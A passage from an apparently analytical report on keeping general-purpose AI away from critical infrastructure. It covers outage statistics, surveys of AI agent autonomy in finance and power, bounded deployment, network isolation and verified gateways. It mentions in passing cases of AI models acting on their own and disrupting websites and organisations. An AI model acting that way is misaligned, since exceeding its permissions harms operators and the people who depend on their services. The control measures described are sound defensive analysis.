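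The safest response to the CrowdStrike failure was to test updates before installing them. But when an update fixes a newly announced flaw, each day of testing gives attackers more time to exploit it. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping a system, testing lowers that to 1 in 500, and attackers have a 1 in 2,000 chance each day of exploiting the flaw. If an attack and a failed patch do equal damage, testing is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 16 days. If an attack does ten times as much damage, the limit falls to 1.6 days. If AI also makes attackers ten times more likely to succeed, the limit falls to less than four hours, so a careful operator has to install patches almost as fast as one that does no testing.

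This pressure was already present when a series of outages struck in November 2026. The causes below come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Date | What stopped | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and other workplace tools, worldwide | A failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
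| 13 November | US flights, for over four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
| 16 November | Some payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected hardware systems |
| 16 November | Departures at United Airlines | A system outage, with no further detail |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Sign-ins at Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
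| 17 November | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

Many people suspected AI. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) appeared the day after the last of these outages. But Microsoft said that AI and agents had not caused its failure, and the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or resulted from a cyberattack. A cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system became public that month, but nobody has tied it to the outages.

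The clustering is less remarkable than it looks. If the world averages three independent outages of this size a week, about 3 per cent of weeks, or one or two a year, will have seven or more. Journalists also look harder for outages after a big one, so a sign-in problem at a hotel chain might not have made the news in a quieter week.

The NSA is the exception. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws the month before. Clayton's account is compatible with the agency's, since patching is a form of maintenance. If he is right, AI contributed to the outage without making a mistake, because it helped find flaws that people then had to fix in a hurry. The pressure to patch quickly continued on 17 November itself, when US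 authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw in Java that the startup Calif had found with AI's help.

Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work caused some limited outages and delays elsewhere. AI outside a niche of verified systems can cause such disruptions inside it, even if every AI involved works as intended. This also strengthens the case for verified software at the boundary, because a gateway with a sound proof should need fewer urgent patches.

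### Whether AI has started a cascade

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a failure of general-purpose AI that spread from one critical infrastructure to another. In the documented cases where a model acted on its own, it affected individual websites and organisations. Amazon disputes the AI's role in its case, and the NSA outage is at most an indirect effect.

This absence is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If events occur at a steady average rate of three per period, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a given period. AI agents with broad permissions have been in common use for perhaps two years, so seeing no cascades in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 a year.

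Some cases may also go unrecognised. A bug in a program written by AI looks like any other bug, and a company that traces an outage to a faulty update may never publish who or what wrote it. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident, even though it had its models' complete transcripts. A power company would normally have no transcripts from an agent used by its supplier. Unless the supplier had logged what the agent did, investigators would have the same problem the Spanish inquiry had with plants that kept no fault records.

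## Surveys of general-purpose AI in these sectors

Nobody has documented a cascade started by general-purpose AI, possibly because operators still keep it away from anything critical. Surveys that ask firms which AI they use and what they let it do can test this explanation. They can also help estimate the cost of a niche. If general-purpose AI has barely reached control rooms, regulators could keep it out at little expense, but operators who already rely on it would have to rebuild their systems.

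### What British financial firms use

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, have surveyed the industry's use of AI four times. They published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which covered agents. The table combines DIGIT's figures with those in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) and FIN.'s *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*, which covers the 2024 survey. High-materiality systems are the ones a firm considers most important.

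| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that use general-purpose models | 17% | 56% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| AI systems that firms rate as high-materiality | 16% | 7% |
| High-materiality systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Cloud relationships with the three largest providers | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warn that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys. Some categories also differ. For example, the 17 per cent for 2024 refers to foundation models, while the 56 per cent for 2026 refers to generative AI.

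The share of high-materiality systems fell, but Wraight adds that their number was higher than in 2024. The total number of reported AI systems must therefore have more than doubled, so most of the additions were minor tools. Outside suppliers' share of the high-materiality systems also grew, so the number they supply must have risen by about half or more.

These percentages depend heavily on a few firms, since ten firms reported 43 per cent of all the systems. Almost half the respondents reported ten or fewer systems each. If the ten largest reporters bought a quarter of their systems from outside, the other firms would have bought about half of theirs. A typical small firm may therefore buy a larger share of its systems from suppliers than the 39 per cent average.

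Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 that found 21 per cent of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. The regulators' latest figure at the time was 75 per cent. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, so a sample with many small firms gives a lower figure. Finastra, an IT supplier, found in 2026 that all but 1 per cent of British financial firms used AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’*. None of these figures measures whether AI could stop a payment, which depends on what the firms let it do.

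### What the agents may do

The regulators asked the 105 firms how much freedom they gave their AI agents. A firm could report more than one kind.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support staff in making decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little live supervision | 2% |

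Firms that skipped the full questionnaire may use agents less. But even if none of those 91 firms used agents, 43 per cent of all respondents would still use them.

The last row is reassuring for anyone who wants to keep payments separate. The most common agents helped with office productivity and coding. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

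The second row is less reassuring, because about 48 firms already let agents act within preset rules. These rules resemble the pump rule but may not be backed by a proof. For example, a bank might cap the size of each transaction without working out what a thousand permitted transactions could do together.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), concluded that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with apparently limited use in critical functions so far. The evidence is limited because the authorities define AI in different ways, most of their reporting schemes are voluntary, and just over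 half of the supervisors that collect AI data publish any of it.

### The same few suppliers

The three largest providers account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported. Suppose a bank arranges for a second bank to process its payments in an emergency, and each bank independently chooses one cloud provider. If the top three providers split their 79 per cent evenly, the chance that both banks use the same one of them is 3 × 0.263², or 21 per cent, and any other split makes it higher. At least one in five such backups would therefore use the same cloud provider as the service it is meant to replace, so a single outage could stop both.

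Models looked less concentrated than cloud services in 2024. The three largest model providers accounted for 44 per cent of those that firms named, and the three largest data providers for 33 per cent. This lower concentration is less reassuring if the models run on the same few clouds. The Financial Stability Board reports that global technology companies increasingly offer both models and the infrastructure to run them.

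Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24 per cent of respondents had deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77 per cent for the systems they built themselves, and that 81 per cent relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances. An engineer proving something about a payment system would have to turn those assurances into precise assumptions, and about three-quarters of these firms would lack the deep knowledge needed to check them.

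Britain's Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, which brings them under the regulators' oversight. Verified AI for payments would therefore probably have to cover cloud providers as well as banks. An Amazon cloud outage disrupted Lloyds Bank in October 2025, and verified AI at the bank could not have prevented it.

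### Forecasts and records in the power sector

The evidence on electricity comes from fewer organisations. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026), by the British government's AI champion for clean energy, draws on about 80 responses to two surveys, one of technology providers and research organisations and the other of utilities and network companies. Yu also interviewed more than 40 experts and held four round tables. The most prominent uses of AI were controlling and operating the grid, maintaining equipment, planning, and supporting electricity markets.

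Yu concluded that the use of AI remains "partial rather than systemic". Letting software run grid functions autonomously within set limits was not mature or common anywhere in the world. Promising tools often stayed in trials, partly because the whole system gains from them while individual companies bear the costs and risks. Kunreuther and Heal found the same gap between private and shared benefit in airline security. In power grids, this gap has slowed the adoption of AI, but it would also discourage companies from paying to verify the AI.

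Much of the AI in these sectors is not general-purpose. Open Climate Fix, a British startup, predicts solar output from weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that this system halved the solar forecasting errors of Britain's electricity system operator and saves it £30 million a year in reserve costs. A strict niche would exclude even a specialised solar forecaster like this, as it would a chatbot, unless the forecaster had a proof.

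The saving shows how a forecast can affect safety without controlling anything. Reserve is spare capacity that the operator pays for in case the forecast is wrong. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve and the operator keeps reserve equal to three times the typical error (the standard deviation). Supply then falls short by more than the reserve in about 0.13 per cent of hours. If a better forecast halves the errors, the operator can halve the reserve and be as safe as before. But if a faulty data feed later returns the errors to their old size, the smaller reserve will be insufficient in nearly 7 per cent of hours, about 50 times as often, until somebody notices the fault. A verified controller could share out the remaining reserve correctly and still not have enough.

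The system operator is also moving towards AI that is closer to control of the grid. Its Volta programme includes the Grand Optimiser, a project to improve how the grid directs power plants and batteries, using several digital models that work over different periods. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), the final report of the government's review, came out in September 2026. It recommends faster use of proven AI and clear governance as AI becomes more autonomous.

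Generative AI has also reached equipment records. In February 2026 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, met an energy company and its technology partner to examine a pilot. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a generative system that would help sort old equipment data, fill in missing entries (partly with synthetic data) and build a structured model of the company's assets. The company hopes to use the result for predictive maintenance and a digital twin, a detailed simulation of its equipment. One pilot cannot show how common such projects are, but it does show a route into a verified system that a boundary around the control room would not cover.

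Engineers who write a world model take their numbers from such records. The proof about the invented water utility assumes that its pumps deliver 1,000 cubic metres an hour. Suppose the original paperwork was lost, a language model filled in 1,000, and the pumps really deliver 700. At the heaviest demand of 800 cubic metres an hour, the tank can fall to the fire reserve of 3,000 cubic metres with the pumps off. The rule then runs them at full power, but the level keeps falling, and an hour later the tank holds only 2,900. The proof-checking program would have accepted the proof, because it checks the reasoning and not how much the pumps actually deliver.

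Participants at the Ofgem session warned that synthetic data could introduce safety-critical errors or misplaced confidence, and they wanted records that clearly distinguish authoritative data from the AI's inferences. They were also concerned about off-the-shelf language models and about depending on outside suppliers for hosting and databases.

American utilities face similar questions. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* collects headlines about an audit of utilities' AI use in New York, which cited a risk in "growing dependency", and about a forecasting partnership between Google and the utility Santee Cooper. Google thus supplies both banks and power companies, although a forecasting project and a bank's cloud service may have little else in common.

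### Telecoms, water and laboratories

Surveys of the whole economy give a rough baseline for the other three sectors. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. These results suggest light office use, but they give almost no evidence about whether AI can open a valve or change a router's settings.

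For a telecoms operator, the more important question is whether staff use AI to manage the network, as Rogers planned to do after its 2022 outage. If an operator diagnoses faults with a model in a distant data centre and connects to it over its own network, an outage could cut off access to the model when staff need it. Keeping a copy of the model on site would avoid that problem, but the model could still make mistakes.

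A water utility that has no general-purpose AI of its own may still depend on companies that use it. The utility pays suppliers through banks, most of which now use agents, and runs its pumps on power from companies that are trying out AI for forecasting and maintenance. Since electricity is one of its most important dependencies, the utility could learn more about its own exposure from Yu's findings about the grid than from a survey of other water companies.

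In laboratories, office AI is likely to appear first in ordering, record-keeping and reporting, where staff already work with text. A failure there could still stop a hospital's operations, as the Synnovis attack did. But some laboratory equipment is a good place for a boundary. A verified controller on a DNA synthesis machine could block every sequence on a list of dangerous ones, whether a person or an AI agent had ordered it, but it would not block dangerous sequences missing from the list.

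### Shared models, unapproved tools and bounded deployment

*SoK*, the review by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes four ways that problems with AI might spread across these sectors. Older dependencies between infrastructures gain new software links, so that a manipulated demand forecast can disturb the equipment that protects the grid. Automated decisions can pass a failure on before staff can intervene. Operators that share a model, or a channel for updating it, can receive the same flaw at once. And AI systems meant to protect equipment can react to one another and amplify a disturbance, as in a feedback loop that fails the small-gain condition.

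The evidence for these mechanisms is thin, as the CSIRO researchers admit. They used 157 of the 226 sources they kept for the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 for spread between systems. One of the works they list as representative on spread is the 2001 paper by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, written long before today's general-purpose AI. The CSIRO researchers say there are few sources because such cascades are hard to observe, and warn that their counts measure what people have written about, not how often such events occur.

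*SoK* is more concrete about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval or records. Staff may use public chatbots for troubleshooting, writing code, analysing incidents or supporting operational decisions. The main risk it identifies is that sensitive data leaves the organisation, but staff may also act on the chatbot's answers. A technician who asks why a level sensor reads too high may apply the suggested correction, and the proof's assumption that the sensor is off by at most 200 cubic metres would then be false. The proof's owner would have no reason to check the proof again, because nobody recorded the change.

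For high-risk or irreversible actions, the researchers recommend what they call bounded deployment. An operator may use unverified AI, but limits what it can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. The AI might read data without changing it, use tools only through an intermediary that checks each request, and need human approval before affecting equipment. The operator also keeps a way to undo changes and a conventional fallback.

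This is easier to adopt than the niche proposal, since it needs no proof about the AI, and the permissions could run on a verified kernel such as seL4. Human approval is its weak point. If an assistant made 20 recommendations a day and 1 per cent were dangerous, there would be 73 dangerous recommendations a year. An alert operator who caught 90 per cent of them would let about seven through. An operator who caught only half, because the recommendations are usually right or an emergency is under way, would let through about 37. *SoK* itself warns that operators rely too heavily on AI and that machine-speed decisions can outpace approval. Limits enforced by software do not depend on an operator's alertness, so approval is better as an extra check than as the main one.

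### How far inside general-purpose AI already is

On a favourable reading of the surveys, general-purpose AI is still peripheral to critical systems. Very few financial firms let agents act with broad autonomy, the Financial Stability Board found little use in critical functions, and Yu found no mature autonomous grid control anywhere. If so, a government that required verified AI for the final commands to a power station or a payment system would have little general-purpose AI to remove, and could still keep the two kinds of AI separate, as confining verified AI to critical infrastructure requires.

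On the less favourable reading, AI can change what a controller does without sending it commands. Banks use agents to write code. Operations and IT account for about 31 per cent of the AI systems that British financial firms report, up from 22 per cent in 2024, and no other area accounts for more than 11 per cent. Staff in those departments install updates and decide who has access to what. The CrowdStrike outage began with an update to a security tool that did not control pumps or payments.

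Both the first reading, about who gives the orders, and the second, about what shapes those orders, fit the figures. For the niche proposal, they differ in which influences a proof can neutralise.

AI-written code is the easiest to handle. A proof checker applies the same test whoever wrote the program, so a controller that an AI agent has rewritten is no less trustworthy once it passes. The code around the controller isn't checked this way. Advice is harder because it reaches the equipment through a person, but a verified rule can limit what that person may order, just as the pump rule limits the AI. Data and records are the hardest because a proof assumes they are correct. A niche that let AI write its code but kept AI-inferred numbers out of its world models would be safer than one that did the reverse.

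The surveys therefore support a boundary around final commands, which operators in finance and electricity could probably draw now. They give much less support to the idea that a verified system could be free of influence from general-purpose AI. Each further use of general-purpose AI in forecasting, maintenance or record-keeping adds another assumption to check.

### What questionnaires miss

Surveys miss undeclared use because respondents can report only what they know about. In the British survey, 94 per cent of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for leaks or periodic reviews of their systems. A firm with a policy but no monitoring might report in good faith that a department uses no AI when all its staff use a chatbot.

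Suppliers' own use is also hard to count. A bank can list the AI products it buys, but it may not realise that an AI agent helped to write an ordinary accounting program. If one software supplier in five uses AI to write code, and suppliers decide independently, a firm with 20 suppliers has about a 99 per cent chance of running some of that code. The CSIRO researchers recommend inventories that record where each AI component came from and what it depends on, though they judge the tools for this to be immature. Knowing a component's origin also does not establish whether it behaves safely.

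The surveys also do not measure how strongly a failure would pass from one organisation to another. They help to estimate n in Kunreuther and Heal's formula, the number of neighbours that use unverified AI, but not q, the chance that each passes a failure on. Verification removes most of a utility's risk when q is low and almost none when q is high, so a count of neighbours alone cannot show whether verification is worth buying. The regulators did ask firms how worried they were, and about 40 per cent rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, while 63 per cent expected to do so within one to three years. These ratings are opinions about q, and most of the firms lack deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI.

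Better data would require linking survey responses to data on firms' dependencies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports only anonymised, aggregated results, which protects the firms but prevents outsiders from tracing which banks share a model or a data centre. The Financial Stability Board found that many authorities collect incident reports but cannot easily tell which incidents involved AI, and that few collect data on whether firms' AI systems lead them to act alike.

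Operators can measure some of their dependence on AI themselves. The CSIRO researchers recommend exercises in which staff practise running a degraded system. A water utility could switch off a supplier's AI forecasts for a day and record how much its pumping costs and tank levels changed. It could also feed false forecasts to a test copy of the controller, since a supplier that keeps sending wrong forecasts may do more harm than one that stops sending them.

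## How well built and legal boundaries hold

Requiring a proof for every final command protects the pumps only if nobody can reach them by another path. Engineers have tried for decades to close those paths, and lawmakers have had to decide which systems to protect. Their record is a good guide to whether verified AI could be confined to critical infrastructure.

### Zones, one-way links and air gaps

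Engineers usually divide an operator's network into zones of machines with similar security needs. Traffic may pass between zones only through controlled channels called conduits. The invented water utility might put its pump controllers in one zone and its billing computers in another, with a firewall between them. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners in six other countries advise operators to start every connection from inside the operational technology, so that no port has to be open to connections from outside. A supplier's engineer who needs access connects to an intermediate computer, which relays the session and lets the operator monitor it.

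A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A light source at one end of an optical fibre sends data to a detector at the other, and there is no return path. A diode pointing out of the plant lets an outside AI read the tank levels but not send its forecasts back, while one pointing in admits the forecasts along with any errors in them. To pump when electricity is cheap, the controller needs the day's hourly prices, which are only 24 numbers that an operator could check and type in. A false price would cost money but would not use up the fire reserve, because the pump rule overrides the AI whenever the tank gets too low or too full.

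An air gap is the absence of any network connection. Air gaps, diodes and zones all protect against bad input but not against loss of service, because a separated controller still needs electricity. A single fault can also affect both sides of the boundary if they run the same supplier's software.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, distinguishes separation from isolation in its technical advice on isolating vital systems. A system is physically separate if it shares no switches, computers or other active equipment with the rest of the organisation, and it can be isolated if it can keep working when disconnected. A plant with its own cables and switches might still stop when cut off if its computers check passwords or set their clocks through head office.

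Many operators divide their networks more cheaply by configuring switches that all the zones share. The Directorate calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure, because an intruder who takes over the switches can undo the controls.

### How the separation wears away

Internet links have replaced many of the dedicated wires that infrastructure once used, as ARIA noted when it changed its programme. These links usually have a sensible purpose, such as letting a supplier repair a pump controller remotely.

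At the invitation of a US critical infrastructure operator, CISA and the Coast Guard searched its networks for intruders (CISA, 2025). They found none, but the team could connect to the industrial control network from an ordinary office workstation with an ordinary account, because the restrictions that should have blocked the connection were misconfigured. The computers meant to control access to that network lacked the extra protection and monitoring they needed. Scripts on the workstations contained administrator passwords in plain text, and the team used one to take over a second machine.

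CISA found no intruders, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the operator kept too few logs for CISA to check for every technique on its list. One volunteer can't represent a whole country, but an operator that invites inspectors is probably not the most careless.

Surveys suggest that such weaknesses are common. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that 22 per cent of organisations had a cybersecurity incident in the past year, and that 40 per cent of incidents disrupted operations. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 9 per cent of all organisations suffered a disruption. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that half the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through suppliers' remote maintenance. Fewer than 15 per cent of organisations had advanced controls on remote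 access.

These rates depend heavily on who answers and what counts as an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over Half of Organizations Report Serious OT Security Incidents* describes a separate SANS poll of just over 180 professionals, in which more than half reported an incident. The route they named most often, at 58 per cent, was a compromise of office IT. Both polls point to the connection between the office and the plant as a common way in.

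A compromised supplier can also put many operators at risk at once. Itron, which sells technology to water, gas and electricity utilities in more than 100 countries, disclosed that intruders had reached its internal systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. An air gap gives only partial protection against compromised suppliers, because an isolated plant still takes in software and files. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached them on USB drives.

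CISA and four partner agencies have concluded that network location is a poor reason to trust anyone. CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026) reports their advice to assume that intruders are already inside and to check each request by identity, context and risk. Under the niche proposal, then, a proof about a controller should not assume that every command from inside the control room is legitimate.

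### Advice on AI in the plant

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for operators in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They expect small predictive models to run near the equipment, for tasks such as detecting a failing bearing, and large language models to run in the office layers. They judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. When an outside AI needs plant data, they want the plant to send the data out without giving the AI a standing connection into the plant. They also say that any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

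This is close to the bounded deployment the CSIRO researchers recommend. The agencies would let an unverified model recommend actions, and allow some active control with a person involved. Their approach therefore has the same weakness of relying on operators to notice mistakes. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and that AI can increase the risk of cascading failures by linking actions more tightly.

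The agencies also note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. An operator who buys one takes on a new dependency. The agencies advise operators to ask whether the supplier can run the AI on site, and to insist on an off switch for it.

### Verified gateways for old equipment

ARIA's £20 million call of May 2026 targets the weak connections that the audit and surveys describe. Operators often cannot replace old controllers without interrupting service, so the call favours verified components that fit in front of existing equipment, at points that much of the traffic must pass through. It budgets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team, typically two to four people. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs, which would help neighbouring companies check whether a gateway's guarantee meets their own assumptions.

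One sample target from Dalrymple's former programme is software that manages remote access over WireGuard, a widely used method of encrypting private links. The proof would show that each device can reach only the machines that the access policy allows, including after a device loses its permission. This would prevent a supplier's forgotten account from remaining a way in. But the example assumes that identities are issued correctly, and the proof would still be correct if an intruder got through the gateway by stealing a properly issued identity.

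Another sample target would route every command from an AI system through a chain of checks before it reaches a tool or machine. The proof covers the routing but not whether the checks are adequate. This target would combine well with the pump rule, which has its own proof.

The call covers only purely technical attacks, which it estimates cause 30 to 40 per cent of losses. If verified gateways prevented three-quarters of those losses, total losses would fall by about 23 to 30 per cent. The call's exclusions include misconfiguration and supply-chain compromise, which account for much of what went wrong at the operator CISA inspected and at Itron.

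The estimate is also rough, because the call takes it from two industry reports on breaches across the whole economy, which mainly count how attackers got in. The share of losses could be different, and so could the share in water or power. AI that finds software flaws quickly may also raise the technical share. In 2024 attackers exploited serious flaws in Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks products designed to keep intruders out. Verified replacements would remove much of that danger even if staff kept making mistakes.

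### Running cut off

Governments have begun to ask operators to prepare for the boundary to fail. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asked them to be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It kept that target in its detailed advice of July 2026, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. CISA launched its own version, CI Fortify, in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to be able to run isolated "for weeks to months". It also wants them to assume that telecoms, internet links, vendors and upstream suppliers will be unreliable, and that intruders already have some access to the controls. CI Fortify is voluntary guidance for all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical (ComplexDiscovery, *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection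 Playbook for Critical Infrastructure*).

The Directorate's 2026 advice includes a five-step plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column of the table applies those steps to the invented water utility.

| Step | What the operator cuts | What the water utility would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the controls | Send engineers to the site |
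| 2 | Remote access from its own offices | Make changes from the control room |
| 3 | All links between the controls and other networks | Carry prices, forecasts and billing data by hand |
| 4 | Less important links to other operators' control systems | Arrange matters with neighbours by telephone or radio |
| 5 | Everything else | Rely on local sensors and staff |

The early steps are cheap, and they close the routes that intruders use most. The last step is expensive if the sites are scattered. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A utility with 20 unattended stations would need about 100 more staff and would have to train them before the emergency.

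The Directorate concedes that physical isolation may be impossible for operators who depend on a telecoms company to link distant sites. It tells them to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and to encrypt everything with their own dedicated devices. Encryption stops the carrier from altering a tank reading unnoticed, but it cannot keep the line working, so the pump controller needs a rule for what to do when readings stop.

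Evidence that operators can manage without their automation is limited but encouraging. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, partly by operating the companies' control screens remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. The companies still had switches that people could operate and staff who knew how to use them. In November 2023 attackers disabled a controller at a pressure-boosting station of the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff there switched to manual operation. The same group attacked controllers of the same make at other utilities, so these incidents had a shared cause.

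Three months is much longer than either emergency lasted, and the Ukrainian companies' control centres had still not fully recovered two months later. The Australian agency warned that operators may initially struggle to isolate their vital systems completely. It recommends testing all of those systems together, because testing them one at a time can miss a dependency that several share. As of May 2026, CISA had begun only the first couple of assessments of how well operators can run in isolation.

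According to Cybersecurity Dive, Nick Andersen, then CISA's acting director, pointed out that energy and transport companies can choose which customers to serve first, but water systems aren't designed for that.

Isolation brings its own risks, since isolated machines miss security updates and staff have to carry data in on removable drives. Databases recorded about 9,500 new software flaws a month in 2026, so more than 28,000 would accumulate worldwide during a three-month isolation. Few would affect any one utility, but its staff would have to find and fix those before reconnecting.

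Isolation also conflicts with the use of outside AI. A utility that buys its pumping forecasts from a cloud company can meet the three-month target only if it can pump without the forecasts or keep a copy of the model on site. The copy would gradually lose accuracy as conditions changed. A verified rule inside the plant needs no outside connection to keep limiting whatever controller remains.

### Islands, generators and fuel

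An operator that isolates its network still depends on the main grid for electricity unless it has a generator or a microgrid. A microgrid is a group of local generators, batteries and customers that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. When it disconnects, which is called islanding, its own equipment must set the frequency and voltage and keep supply equal to demand.

After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a microgrid in Sendai powered a hospital through a grid outage of more than two days. Its gas engines could run because the gas pipeline had survived. The hospital had replaced most of its dependence on the grid with dependence on gas, which helped in that disaster but might hurt in another.

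The invented water utility can choose between several kinds of backup. Suppose its pumps lift water 50 metres and 70 per cent of their power goes into lifting it. Meeting peak demand of 800 cubic metres an hour takes about 156 kilowatts, and a diesel generator would burn roughly 1,000 litres a day to supply it. These are upper estimates, because demand is usually below its peak. A week's fuel fits in a modest tank. Three months would need about 90,000 litres, or two and a half road tankers, and diesel deteriorates in storage. Beyond a week or two, the utility would depend on deliveries, and every other operator would be competing for them.

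A 2018 study by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that microgrids cost an average of about $2.1 million to $4 million per megawatt, depending on the type of customer. At those prices, 160 kilowatts for the pumps would cost roughly $340,000 to $640,000, and small systems tend to cost more per kilowatt. A diesel generator would cost much less, but a microgrid with solar panels or batteries can also cut the utility's electricity bill on ordinary days.

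Microgrids protect against loss of service but can let bad input through if outsiders can control them. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to manage generators, batteries and cooling from their most protected networks, because an intruder on the office network could otherwise switch off these backup systems.

An island is also one of the easier places to use a proof, because its world model needs to cover only the local machines and customers. Engineers could try to prove that the controller keeps supply and demand in balance after any single generator fails.

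### What connected grids lose by separating

Connected grids share their reserves. Suppose four grids have independent forecasting errors of the same typical size, and each holds spare capacity equal to three times that size, for a total of 12 times. When the grids are connected, their errors partly cancel, and the typical combined error is only twice that of one grid. A total reserve of six times one grid's typical error then gives the same protection, so separating the grids would double the reserve that customers pay for. If a heatwave or a common forecasting model makes all the errors move together, connecting the grids saves nothing.

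Having few connections to other grids made the Texas blackout of February 2021 worse. During that month's freeze, the state's grid operator had to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, many for days. The grid's links to its neighbours could carry only about 1,220 megawatts, or 6 per cent of the shortfall. Grids to the north and east were also short of power, but they drew up to about 13,000 megawatts from regions further east and cut customers off for hours rather than days. The freeze also disabled Texan gas supplies, so more imports would have reduced the blackout but might not have prevented it.

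Spain's connection to France began supplying power 11 minutes after the 2025 collapse. In some of the simulations by Korkali and colleagues, better-coupled networks also had fewer large blackouts. But Portugal lost power because of its connection to Spain. An operator therefore gains most from a connection it normally keeps but can cut quickly in an emergency.

But disconnecting can harm the neighbours, as it did when the data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together in July 2026. Microgrids with identical trigger settings could cause the same problem, so their specifications would need similar limits on disconnecting, and a grid operator would have to check the combined effect of those limits.

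### Laboratories and displacement

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have physical boundaries, such as airlocks, filters and fans that keep air flowing inwards. These boundaries can fail when ordinary utilities, such as drains and power, fail. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared old drains. Investigators thought that leaking pipes, heavy rain and passing lorries had probably spread it. The institute, the company and the government had discussed replacing the pipes for years without funding the work. The same summer, lightning cut the power for about an hour at a new high-containment building in Atlanta, owned by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its backup generators failed to start. Work with the most dangerous pathogens had not yet begun there. A verified airflow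 controller could not have prevented either failure.

DNA suppliers operate another kind of boundary. Before making an ordered sequence, many compare it with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that screen orders, has estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Screening has rested largely on voluntary commitments and conditions attached to research funding.

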